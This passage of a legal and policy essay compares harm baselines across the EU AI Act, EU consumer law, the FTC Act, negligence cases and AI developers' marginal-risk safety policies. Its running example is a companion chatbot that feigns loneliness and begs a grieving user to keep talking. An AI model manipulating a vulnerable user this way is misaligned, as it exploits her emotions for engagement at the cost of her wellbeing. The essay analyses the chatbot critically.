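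The harm condition can also exempt manipulation from the ban. In another of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. They feel worse for a while, but the long-term health benefit outweighs the discomfort, so the chatbot isn't likely to cause significant harm and the ban doesn't apply. The stated purpose of Article 5 includes protecting people's autonomy, but it does so only when some other significant harm is also likely.

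### Lawful persuasion and common practice

Article 5 does not apply to lawful persuasion. The European Commission describes persuasion as open about its aims, accurate, and respectful of people's ability to choose for themselves, and manipulation as usually covert and often exploiting psychological weaknesses. Persuasion can appeal to emotion. An app may also use subliminal techniques to teach a language if users are told and freely agree.

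The guidelines also repeat a clarification from the Act's preamble that "common and legitimate commercial practices", such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. A practice must be both common and legitimate, so Nora's company can't defend the plea just by showing that every other companion app begs too. It would also have to argue that begging is legitimate, which is a question about norms.

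Common practice still has some influence. The guidelines encourage companies to follow industry standards to prevent unintended harm. They also treat compliance with other laws, including consumer law, as a sign that a practice is lawful persuasion. EU consumer law in turn defines the care businesses owe partly by what honest businesses do.

### The average consumer

The AI Act takes much of its wording from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Under the directive's general test, a practice is unfair if it is contrary to "professional diligence" and is likely to materially distort the economic behaviour of the average consumer. Material distortion means appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The directive's separate rules against misleading and aggressive practices also depend on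 a changed decision, and none of these tests requires significant harm.

The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. Judges decide for themselves how a typical consumer would react, rather than calculating an average, and the standard is largely a norm about how much care consumers should take. A practice that works only on people who take less care is not unfair under the general test. Luzak (2025), in *European “consumer” notion*, points to a recent ruling in which the EU's highest court confirmed that this holds even for a practice that breaches professional diligence, if it would mislead only a very credulous or naive consumer.

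The ruling, known as *Compass Banca*, came in November 2024 and dealt with whether the average consumer has cognitive biases. According to Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, the Italian bank Compass Banca gave customers a contract for optional insurance when they signed for a loan, and some of the insurance covered risks unrelated to the loan. Italy's competition authority found that presenting the two together led people to see them as one inseparable offer, and asked the bank to leave seven days between the signatures. The bank considered this disproportionate and offered other commitments, which the authority thought insufficient. In 2019 the authority fined the bank €4.7 million for an aggressive practice.

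The bank appealed, and an Italian court asked the EU court whether the average consumer should still be *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory. The EU court replied that a reasonably observant and careful consumer can still have cognitive biases, so national courts can take them into account. But a practice isn't unfair merely because there is a risk that a bias is at work. Someone has to show that, in the particular situation, the practice affects the average consumer enough to distort their behaviour materially.

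With the seven-day gap, borrowers would have decided about the insurance once they already had the loan, and those decisions would have been something close to a baseline. Suppose 40 borrowers in 100 buy the insurance on the spot, only 10 would buy it a week later, and those 10 are all among the 40. The practice has then changed 30 decisions, yet most borrowers refuse both times. If "average" meant what most people do, the practice would have no effect on the average consumer. A judge could still decide that a reasonably careful borrower might easily take the two contracts for a package. Hinrichs and De Hert expect courts in different countries to disagree about such cases, and think the ruling makes it rather hard to prove that a bias made a practice unfair.

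For Nora, the company's own experiment is the kind of evidence the ruling calls for. If a practice targets a particular group, the directive defines the average consumer as the average member of that group. A company that advertises to lonely people therefore can't defend itself by pointing out that someone with a full social life would have ignored the plea.

### Honest market practice

Professional diligence is the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from a business, in line with "honest market practice", good faith or both. The definition combines a prevailing-practice baseline with a norm-based one, since "market practice" refers to what businesses do and "honest" excludes some of it. If nine in ten companion apps beg their users to stay, begging is market practice, but someone still has to decide whether it is honest.

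Whether a common practice should count as acceptable depends partly on why it became common. A safety check that every careful firm has adopted is good evidence of what care requires. But Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue in *Digital Fairness Act* that manipulative and addictive design is a predictable result of business models that depend on engagement. If so, the fact that such design is common shows only that many firms have the same incentive. Good faith is useful here because a court can appeal to it to condemn a practice that the whole market follows.

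Diligence also matters less than the general test suggests. In 2013 the EU court considered an Austrian travel agency whose brochure said that certain hotels were available only through it. The agency had contracts guaranteeing this, but the hotels had broken them. The court held that a misleading practice is unfair even if the trader was diligent.

The directive also has a separate test for aggressive practices, which include "undue influence", where a trader uses a position of power to pressure consumers. Nora's lawyer could argue that a company has this kind of power over someone who treats its product as a friend.

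### The Digital Fairness Act

One gap in the case against the chatbot is that the directive protects "transactional" decisions, such as whether to buy or keep a product, and Nora only stayed up talking. The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on November 11, 2026, would help her. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the Act would clarify that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. They present this as consolidating how people already interpret the directive, so a court might reach the same conclusion today.

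The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would repeal the directive and move its substance into a regulation, which applies directly in every member country. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would also ban businesses from running online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. The word "otherwise" suggests that manipulation is one way of distorting behaviour. If so, the counterfactual baseline remains, and the new ban would differ from the AI Act's mainly in not requiring significant harm.

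The proposal would avoid the counterfactual for some practices by listing deceptive designs that are unfair in all circumstances. For a design on this list, no one has to work out what a consumer would have done without it, because lawmakers have already made that comparison. The Commission could add designs later without a new law. Companies might face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

The proposal would also change who counts as vulnerable. The directive refers to infirmity, age and credulity, and the new text would add any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. Someone who turned to a chatbot after her husband died would have a good claim to this protection, though ordinary loneliness might not be serious enough.

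None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the member governments still have to take positions, and the rules would apply only a year after entering into force. Businesses had opposed new rules since well before the proposal. In March, DIGITALEUROPE's *DFA Industry Joint Letter March 2026* (2026) cited the Commission's review board, which had found the evidence for such a law insufficient. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, reports the Commission's estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion in consumer harm a year, including the value of lost time, but thinks the proposal still leaves users too much to do themselves.

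### Deception and unfairness in the United States

The United States has no federal law specifically against manipulation by AI. The main federal consumer law on the subject is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies separate tests for unfairness and deception.

Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances about something material. A claim is material if it is likely to affect what people choose. If people would have chosen differently without the claim, the FTC treats that as injury in itself. This is a counterfactual baseline much like the European one, and here too no further harm is necessary.

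The reasonable consumer resembles the average consumer, with two differences. Misleading a significant minority of reasonable people is enough, so the 30 borrowers in the insurance example could be enough on their own. The same claim can also have several reasonable interpretations. When a practice targets a group such as children or people with an illness, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. The FTC generally does not act against obvious exaggeration, such as the café's claim to have the best coffee in the world.

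Congress wrote the unfairness test into the FTC Act in 1994. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The test doesn't require anyone to have been misled and, unlike professional diligence, doesn't refer to what honest businesses do.

The FTC used it in 2022 against Epic Games, which makes the video game *Fortnite*. According to the FTC's complaint, a confusing button layout let players buy something with a single press while waking the game from sleep mode, waiting for it to load or trying to preview an item. Children could also spend money without their parents' consent, and Epic locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies. Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds and not to charge players without their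 clear consent.

The buttons easily fit each part of the test. Players lost money, and they couldn't reasonably avoid the loss because they didn't know that pressing a button would charge them. The benefits depend on the baseline. Players gained a game that millions of them enjoyed if the baseline is having no *Fortnite*, but the confusing arrangement gave them nothing compared with the same game with clearer buttons. The statute refers to the benefits of a "practice", which supports the narrower comparison. In its public response, Epic said that long-standing industry practices were no longer enough. The case settled, so no court ruled on these questions.

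Nora's case is harder. The claim that the chatbot is lonely could be deceptive if a reasonable user would believe it. Most people know they are talking to software, but *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) cites an experiment in which some users took a chatbot for a person even after being told what it was. The FTC would also have to show that the claim, rather than politeness, kept people talking.

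Under the unfairness test, the company would say that Nora could have closed the app. The FTC could reply that the plea works by making this harder. In its 1980 statement on unfairness, the FTC said it aims to stop sellers from creating or exploiting obstacles to free choice. But it also said that substantial injury usually involves money or risks to health and safety, and that emotional effects alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. An hour of conversation is therefore weak evidence of substantial injury, unless Nora pays by the minute. Evidence of lost sleep or worsening mental health across many users would strengthen the case.

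| | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | FTC Act, Section 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose reaction counts | Average member of the targeted group, sometimes an individual | Average consumer, or average member of the targeted group | For deception, a reasonable consumer or member of the targeted group |
| Main comparison | The decision without the technique | The decision without the practice | The choice without the claim, or consumers' position without the practice |
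| Harm required | Significant | None beyond the changed decision | Substantial injury for unfairness, none beyond the changed choice for deception |
| Weight of common practice | Some, if it is legitimate | Some, if it is honest | None in the wording of either test |
| The plea to Nora | Probably allowed unless dependency is likely | The strongest case against it | Uncertain |

Companion apps already face legal action over other issues. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists settlements in five wrongful-death cases, a €5 million privacy fine and a 67-page FTC complaint. Several American states have passed their own laws, and California's lets people sue without waiting for a regulator.

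### Too vague, too weak or too broad

Some critics find the AI Act too vague and want clearer definitions. Franklin and colleagues, writing about a 2023 draft, also objected that it dealt only with behaviour. A system could change what people want now and affect what they do much later, when the connection would be hard to trace. The guidelines partly address this by including the formation of opinions and beliefs, but Article 5 itself still requires a decision. If the chatbot gradually convinces Nora that her friends are tiring, her later decision to stay at home won't look like a response to anything it did that evening. Comparing her behaviour with what she would have done without the latest message would miss most of the chatbot's influence.

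Krook thinks the harm threshold leaves people unprotected. The Act does cover harm that builds up over time, but Krook doubts that it will prevent the damage a chatbot can do over months of apparently insignificant conversations, especially to people who are already unwell. Telling users they are talking to an AI may not help either, because there is some evidence that such labels make people trust a chatbot more.

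The Commission has proposed a different approach for children in the EU KIDS Act of September 2026, which Roeingh (2026) describes in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* Providers of AI companions that minors can use would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Providers of general chatbots would have the same obligation. If Nora were fifteen, nobody would need to show that the plea changed a particular decision. But Roeingh asks how to distinguish engagement from dependency, and how a provider can test for harm that may appear only after a long time. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, observe that this proposal and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions, so there is little experience of applying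 it.

The opposite concern is that such laws will catch ordinary persuasion. Charities make people feel guilty to raise money, and shops announce that a sale ends on Sunday. Both tactics change decisions without doing much to help people reason calmly. The guidelines' description of persuasion adds to the concern because it includes explaining how the AI system works and benefiting both sides, and plenty of harmless advertising does neither. This is not a serious danger under Article 5, because the harm threshold excludes nearly all such cases and the European Commission says that the bans should be read narrowly.

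The fear is more reasonable for the Digital Fairness Act, which would have no such threshold. Many subscription services say they are sorry to see a customer go, and a court would have to explain why that is acceptable when Nora's chatbot is not. It could point out that the chatbot poses as a friend, can predict what will work on her and makes its appeal every night. But these are differences of degree, so a company would have trouble knowing in advance where the line was. A blacklist entry against pleading with users who have said goodbye would be much clearer, but companies could then look for other ways to keep people talking, and the Commission would have to keep adding to the list.

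## Reasonable care, common practice and the risks competitors already pose

European consumer law defines professional diligence partly by what honest businesses do. Negligence law has dealt with common practice for much longer, and it applies to almost any activity that can injure someone. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, but to win damages the injured person must also show that this failure caused the injury. Courts therefore use two baselines. They compare the company's conduct with what it should have done, and the injury with what would have happened if it had done so. Common practice bears on what the company should have done.

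### Tugs without radios

In March 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale struck off New Jersey and two of the barges sank. A government station had broadcast warnings, and other tugs that heard them took shelter. The crews of the *Hooper* and *Montrose* missed them because the only radios on board were the crews' private sets, which were not working.

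In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, found tugs inadequately equipped because they lacked decent radio receivers. Judge Learned Hand accepted that hardly any tug companies supplied radios, but such a receiver was cheap, worked reasonably well if maintained, and gave the barges great protection. Hand wrote that common practice in a trade is usually prudent, but a whole trade may be slow to adopt a new device. He added that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". American courts still use that line. According to the decision's citation record, a New York court quoted it in 2000 in a dispute partly about whether a trucker could ignore temperature instructions because they weren't on the shipping document.

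The custom itself was unclear. Only one company equipped its tugs with radios, and the others left it to their crews, some of whom brought their own. Hand counted the owners who supplied and maintained radios, which made the trade look less careful than it would have if he had counted the tugs with a radio on board.

In 1947 Hand turned this kind of reasoning into a formula. A company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which

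B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the loss it would prevent and L is the size of that loss. Suppose that a radio costs $100 a year, and that going without one adds a 1 in 500 chance each year of losing barges and coal worth $100,000. The expected loss is $200, so a careful owner buys the radio. The number of other tugs that carry one doesn't appear in the formula.

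The JOLT Digest, published by a Harvard law journal, applies the formula to a practice now common in AI, having a person check what a system does. Laws that require such an overseer tend to assume that the overseer has the attention and technical knowledge to follow a system that works at superhuman level. An overseer who can't follow the system costs money but doesn't lower P. A company could therefore follow common practice, and spend as much as others do, without taking reasonable care.

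### Why doctors have been treated differently

In medical malpractice cases, courts have often used professional custom as the standard of care. The patient typically needs another doctor to testify that competent doctors would have acted differently, so a doctor who followed clinical guidelines usually has a strong defence. In England, a 1957 ruling protected doctors who followed a practice accepted by a responsible body of medical opinion, even if other doctors disagreed.

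A well-known exception is *Helling v. Carey*, a 1974 Washington Supreme Court case. Barbara Helling lost much of her sight to glaucoma at 32. Her eye specialists had not tested her eye pressure until it was too late, and experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test people under 40, because only about 1 in 25,000 of them has the disease. The court quoted *The T.J. Hooper* and found the doctors negligent anyway, since the test was cheap and harmless and blindness is a severe loss. Few courts followed the decision, and the result is debatable even under Hand's formula. If a test cost $5, testing 25,000 young patients to find one case would cost $125,000, before counting false alarms.

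*Helling* therefore supports both sides of the argument about custom. One reason to defer to custom is that a common practice is evidently feasible, and anyone can find out about it in advance. Another is that judges and juries see one injured patient and one omitted test, not the thousands of tests that would have found nothing, so they may demand precautions that aren't worth their cost. The argument against deferring is that people in a trade can all save money by omitting the same precaution, and if custom is the whole standard, none of them has a legal reason to be the first to adopt it.

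How far to trust custom should depend partly on who bears the risk. A company that hires tugs can ask about radios and pay more for a tug that has one, so tug owners have some incentive to be careful. But a hospital shut down by hackers who used an AI model isn't a customer of the model's developer, and its losses don't reduce the developer's sales. The usual practice among developers is therefore weak evidence of how much care is worth taking to protect the hospital.

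### What AI developers owe

Developers already owe a general duty of reasonable care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, as an article in Lawfare explains. This duty doesn't come from a contract, so it covers people who have never used the product. Plaintiffs have begun to rely on it. *When AI causes harm* (Yahoudai and Washington-Rothbaum, 2026) describes claims that chatbots worsened people's mental health crises and failed to alert anyone who could help to warning signs. Negligence generally governs claims about intangible services such as apps, according to the newsletter fathomai, while a stricter rule often applies to mass-produced goods such as toys.

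What the duty requires is much less clear. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, no single federal standard of care exists for AI, and courts will probably put one together from many sources. Technical standards are an obvious source. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveys how courts have used them in cases about other technologies. Hurwitz and Lu did the survey because they think the debate over AI has concentrated on regulation and neglected tort law, the part of the law most likely to deal with injuries.

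Custom is an unusually weak guide to reasonable care in AI development because so few companies build the most capable models. When thousands of doctors follow a practice, there has been some chance for its faults to emerge. If four or five developers skip the same test, their custom may only reflect the decisions of a few executives who were watching each other, and a court that deferred to it would be letting the defendants set their own legal standard.

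The duty can also require people to use AI. *What To Know As Legal Duty To Consider AI Takes Shape* (Frank and Costa, 2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, said in July 2026 that a professional can fall below the standard of care by failing to use it. An accountant who misses a fraud that a cheap program would have caught is in much the same position as the owner of a tug without a radio.

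Negligence law mostly applies after someone is hurt, and compensation is a poor remedy for a catastrophe because the developer may not have enough money and there may be too many victims to compensate. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) concludes that governments or credibly neutral experts urgently need the power to investigate and reduce the risks of advanced AI beforehand. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have written a duty of reasonable care for AI developers into statute and required them to publish their plans for meeting it, but the governor vetoed it. For now, developers set most of their own standards for catastrophic risk, and some of those standards depend on what other developers do.

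### Counting only what a model adds

Much of this depends on the idea of *marginal risk*, the risk that a system adds to what other available systems and tools already pose. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out the reasoning in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a paper about models that anyone can download and modify. Developers can't monitor how these models are used or take them back, and some people wanted to restrict them because they could help criminals. Kapoor and his co-authors replied that search engines and libraries could help criminals too. If a model explains how to grow a dangerous virus, but a student could find the same explanation online in ten minutes, the model adds little risk.

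They therefore proposed that anyone who claims an open model is dangerous should first describe the threat, then estimate the risk without open models and how well existing defences deal with it, and only then ask what risk the model adds and how hard that added risk would be to defend against. When they applied this to research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found that the studies were not good enough to establish the marginal risk. Often the researchers had shown that a model could help with something harmful without checking what people could already do without it.

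This is the inaction baseline applied to a product release. It corrects a real mistake, but it also handles badly the cases where either of two causes would have been enough, as with the two Wisconsin fires that burned down a house. Suppose two companies release equally capable models in the same week. The chance of a serious attack next year is 1% with neither model and 3% with either or both, because attackers need only one. Each company can truthfully report that its own model adds no risk given the other, even though the two releases together tripled the risk.

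One can avoid this by comparing each model with a world that contains neither, and some of the main safety policies do so by fixing a date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats a model's biological capability as "High" if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's model from last month doesn't count towards the baseline. OpenAI kept this comparison in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in 2026 to comply with Californian and European law. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold for help with novel weapons compares what a team needs when using the model with what it would otherwise need, for example in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

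Anthropic had to make a similar choice about AI that speeds up AI research. Its threshold requires, roughly, that progress has become twice as fast as the company would otherwise expect and twice as fast as in any earlier extended period without much help from AI. In July 2026 the company considered a case in which progress held steady but would have been far slower without AI tools. AI has greatly accelerated research in that case if the baseline is a world without the tools, but not if the baseline is the past. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because it wants to detect the start of runaway improvement and a steady trend may well stay steady.

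### When a rival is less careful

When the baseline is set at a fixed date, competitors' models don't affect which capabilities count as dangerous, but they still matter when a company decides how much protection is enough. OpenAI's internal safety group considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments". This covers other companies' models with the same dangerous capabilities and those companies' known safeguards.

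OpenAI goes further with a clause headed "Marginal risk", which lets it lower its own requirements for a dangerous capability if another company releases a system with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other company and share information to prove it. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared in April 2025.

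The conditions are useful, but they limit OpenAI less than they might seem to. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to get dangerous help, and a rival's stop 50%. Since attackers can go to the rival, OpenAI might reasonably find that dropping to 60% barely changes the overall risk, and its safeguards would still be more protective than the rival's. The rule against undercutting would prevent two companies that both followed the clause from driving each other's safeguards lower and lower. But it lets the least careful company's safeguards determine how far the others can lower theirs, and the clause doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if that company later improves.

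OpenAI may soon replace the clause. It announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was still applying the framework on September 1, when *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

Anthropic's earlier, stricter *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy required the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. This was a norm-based baseline that didn't depend on competitors' behaviour. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry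 should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

Anthropic's current policy states when the company will hold back because of where its competitors stand. The company promises delays only for models that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead of everyone | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
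| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their protection, and delay as needed to do so |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic wrote the new policy because it thinks such a race is likely enough to prepare for. It says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the commitments don't cover, but it doesn't promise to.

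Anthropic does promise to be open about the comparison. If the industry's risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on its own marginal risk being low, it must publish how its models and protections compare with competitors', how much this affected its decision, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and a separate trust that helps to oversee it must both approve. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, summed up the low-marginal-risk defence as "you should see the other guy". Publishing both numbers is a good answer to that, because readers who reject the comparison still have the absolute figure.

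In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind warned that some protections do much less good if only one company adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published the same month, reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Read literally, this means that no later model can qualify once one company's model enables the scenario.

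### "Similarly safe" models

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lets a developer skip some steps, such as evaluation by outside experts, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must have no known features likely to increase the risk, and must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on tests of dangerous capabilities.

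This differs from the competitor clauses because the reference model must itself be acceptable. It must have been on the market before the Code appeared or have gone through the full risk assessment. The developer must also know a good deal about how it works and have no reason to think it unsafe, so a model from a careless and secretive competitor would not qualify. The rule is more lenient for models that were already on the market, since they did not have to go through the Code's assessment.

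The Code is closer to pure marginal reasoning when it deals with theft. Developers don't have to meet its security commitment for a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. That seems sensible, because a thief would gain little by stealing the less capable model.

### Ten small steps

Comparing each new model only with the latest one can miss risk that builds up over many releases. Suppose companies release ten models in a row, each raising the risk of a catastrophe by 5% over the one before. If the risk starts at 100 on some scale, it ends at about 163.

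| Release | Risk | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | +5% | +5% |
| 4 | 122 | +5% | +22% |
| 7 | 141 | +5% | +41% |
| 10 | 163 | +5% | +63% |

If risk starts at 100 and each release raises it by 5%, the risk after ten releases is 100 × 1.05¹⁰, or about 163. A regulator who allowed increases of up to 5% over the latest model would approve all ten. One who allowed a total increase of 20% over the starting level would approve three and stop the fourth. If ten companies each made one of the releases, each could say it had raised the risk by only 5%.

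This example illustrates how the increases compound and doesn't estimate the risk from real models. A release can reduce risk, for example by helping defenders find security flaws before attackers do, and in some areas the marginal risk may be close to zero. But any allowance above zero, not just 5%, will eventually add up to a large increase if the baseline moves each time someone uses the allowance. Small margins could add up in the same way under the Code if developers could use a model approved by comparison as the reference for the next. Requiring every reference model to have passed a full assessment would prevent this, as would comparing each new model with the tools of 2021.

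### Holding back alone

Developers reply that a fixed limit on one company may put it at a serious disadvantage and protect hardly anyone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. On this argument, the world could end up less safe than if the careful developer had continued. OpenAI makes a similar argument for rules that apply to everyone, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), and describes its own pause in training and evaluating its most capable models as a competitive disadvantage.

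Precautions take computing power and time. OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, as Constantin reports. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced on November 30 that it would delay its latest model by six weeks to strengthen protections against hacking, and might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. If a rival releases an equally capable but less protected model in the meantime, the delay will have prevented little misuse.

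These pauses also show that a leading developer can hold back for weeks and remain competitive, but they were too short to show whether it could do so for a year.

The reply assumes that what rivals do is fixed. Anthropic defines marginal risk by reference to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but whether those risks are unavoidable is in dispute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the company's good practices attract job candidates and that other companies then copy those practices. He says that this reduces the overall risk from AI compared with a world without Anthropic. If he is right, competitors respond to what Anthropic does, and they would presumably respond to weaker safeguards as well as to stronger ones. A company that counts its good influence on competitors as a benefit therefore can't treat their carelessness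 as fixed. A full estimate of the risk a release adds would include the risk from other releases it provokes.

Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. But he also wants legislation to slow it down, and the tug case shows how a common rule can help. An owner who bought radios in 1928 took on a cost that most competitors avoided. After 1932, any owner who went without them risked paying for lost barges, so the careful owner was no longer at such a disadvantage. A common rule for AI answers the developers' objection in the same way within the countries that enforce it. It works less well against competitors in countries that don't, and the marginal argument still mostly holds for those competitors.

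### Safer than a human driver

A developer can also compare a system with the people who do the same job now. This avoids a race between developers to be slightly less bad than each other. Good data exist for driving. Waymo's own analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026, found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million miles than comparable human drivers would have had.

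If the comparison is fair, replacing typical human driving with Waymo's on similar roads prevents many injuries, and a city that banned the cars because they sometimes crash would have more people hurt. Someone who judged the cars against a baseline of no crashes would miss this.

The evidence is less conclusive for deaths, which are much rarer than injuries. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each person killed, so comparing death rates reliably takes far more driving than comparing injury rates. The evidence is also limited for conditions that are uncommon in the data.

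"Comparable human drivers" is also a prevailing-practice baseline. It includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a self-driving car could easily beat it and still do worse than a sober, attentive driver. The result would also be different if the car were compared with what a passenger might otherwise have done, such as taking a bus, which is much safer than a car, or staying at home. Human drivers with automatic braking may be a better comparison than human drivers in general if someone is deciding which technology to pay for.

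The average also doesn't determine whether Waymo was negligent in a particular crash. Suppose a car hits a cyclist because the company skipped a cheap software test. The cyclist can apply Hand's formula to that test, and it is no defense that 82 out of 100 people avoided injury elsewhere. Similarly, a tug company that lost fewer barges than its competitors would still have needed a radio.

Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, proposes using injury rates as the legal standard, but with a baseline that tightens over time. An AI system would be negligent if it caused injuries more often than the combined average for humans and AI systems doing the same activity. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers cause 100 injuries, existing robotaxis cause 18, and a new company's robotaxis cause 60. While robotaxis drive 10% of all miles, the combined rate is 92, so the new company's cars meet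 the standard. Once robotaxis drive 90% of all miles, the combined rate is 26, and the same cars would be negligent.

This encourages companies to release only systems that make the roads safer, and it works even when there are few similar systems to compare. But the standard gets stricter only if the other systems on the road are safe. If the first robotaxis had caused 95 injuries instead of 18, the combined rate would never fall below 95, and the newcomer could keep causing 60 even if a cheap sensor would have halved that number.

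## Does judging by common practice hide existing harm?

If a new robotaxi company only has to match the robotaxis already on the road, the injuries that all of them cause count against none of them. Critics can make the same complaint about any definition of harm that takes its baseline from what people commonly do. Step by step, the argument is:

1. To find that conduct harmed someone, we have to compare the result with a baseline.
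2. Many definitions take their baseline from what is common.
3. What is common includes wrongs.
4. Conduct that is no worse than the baseline counts as harmless.
5. So wrongs that are common go uncounted.

There is little reason to doubt the first premise. Harman would deny it, but even her view seems to need a level below which a state counts as bad, and a regulator might well base that level on what most people put up with.

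The second premise is true of fewer definitions than the complaint suggests. It applies to the waiter's tip, the flattery score that uses Reddit users' rate of flattery as its baseline, and the standard that judges a doctor by what other doctors do, but not to the FTC's unfairness test or the EU's rule on consent. However, an inaction baseline can also include common practice. If one factory on the river never opens, its neighbours still discharge 10 units each, so the baseline includes their waste. Some defenders of impact measures go further and assume that the world already suits the people living in it.

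Hardly anyone would dispute the third premise. Slavery, the setting of Nozick's example, was common for centuries.

The fourth premise is the weakest. As Richens and colleagues pointed out about the doctor who follows the guidelines, a score of zero is only relative to the default. Such a score can still hide a lot of harm. Suppose ten identical factories each discharge 10 units when the law allows each 5. Each scores zero compared with the average factory, but together they discharge 50 units more than the law allows and 100 more than if none of them existed.

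This isn't an accident of the numbers. If the factories discharge x₁, x₂, …, x_n and their average is x̄, then

Σ (x_i − x̄) = 0

whatever the individual amounts are. A factory that discharges 12 units scores +2, but others must then be below average by the same total. Such a measure can rank factories, but it can never show that factories as a group do any harm. If all ten doubled their discharge tomorrow, every score would still be zero.

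Judging by common practice doesn't always hide existing harm. Someone who knows that a score of zero means "no worse than common practice" can also check a second measure. But an institution that decides only by the comparison with common practice can't take into account a harm that everyone causes. For example, a company might be allowed to release any model that adds no risk to what its rivals' models already pose, however large that existing risk is.

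Other baselines hide harm too, including idealised ones. In the Columbia Law Review (2025), Hiba Hafiz argues that American antitrust enforcers, who ignored employers' power over workers for decades, still look only for departures from a presumed competitive baseline. On that approach, miserable pay does not count as harm if a competitive market would supposedly set it no higher. With a common-practice baseline, unlike the others, a harm becomes harder to detect as more people cause it.

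### The bakers of New York

The best-known legal version of the complaint concerns *Lochner v. New York* (1905). New York's Bakeshop Act of 1895 barred bakery employees from working more than 10 hours a day or 60 hours a week. The US Supreme Court struck down this limit by five votes to four, ruling that it violated a freedom of contract that the majority found in the Constitution. As Reason's *Lochner and Liberty* recounts, the majority accepted the Act's rules on washrooms, drainage and ceiling heights as health measures, but saw no real link between bakers' hours and anyone's health. Over the next three decades the Court also struck down minimum-wage laws and other protections for workers.

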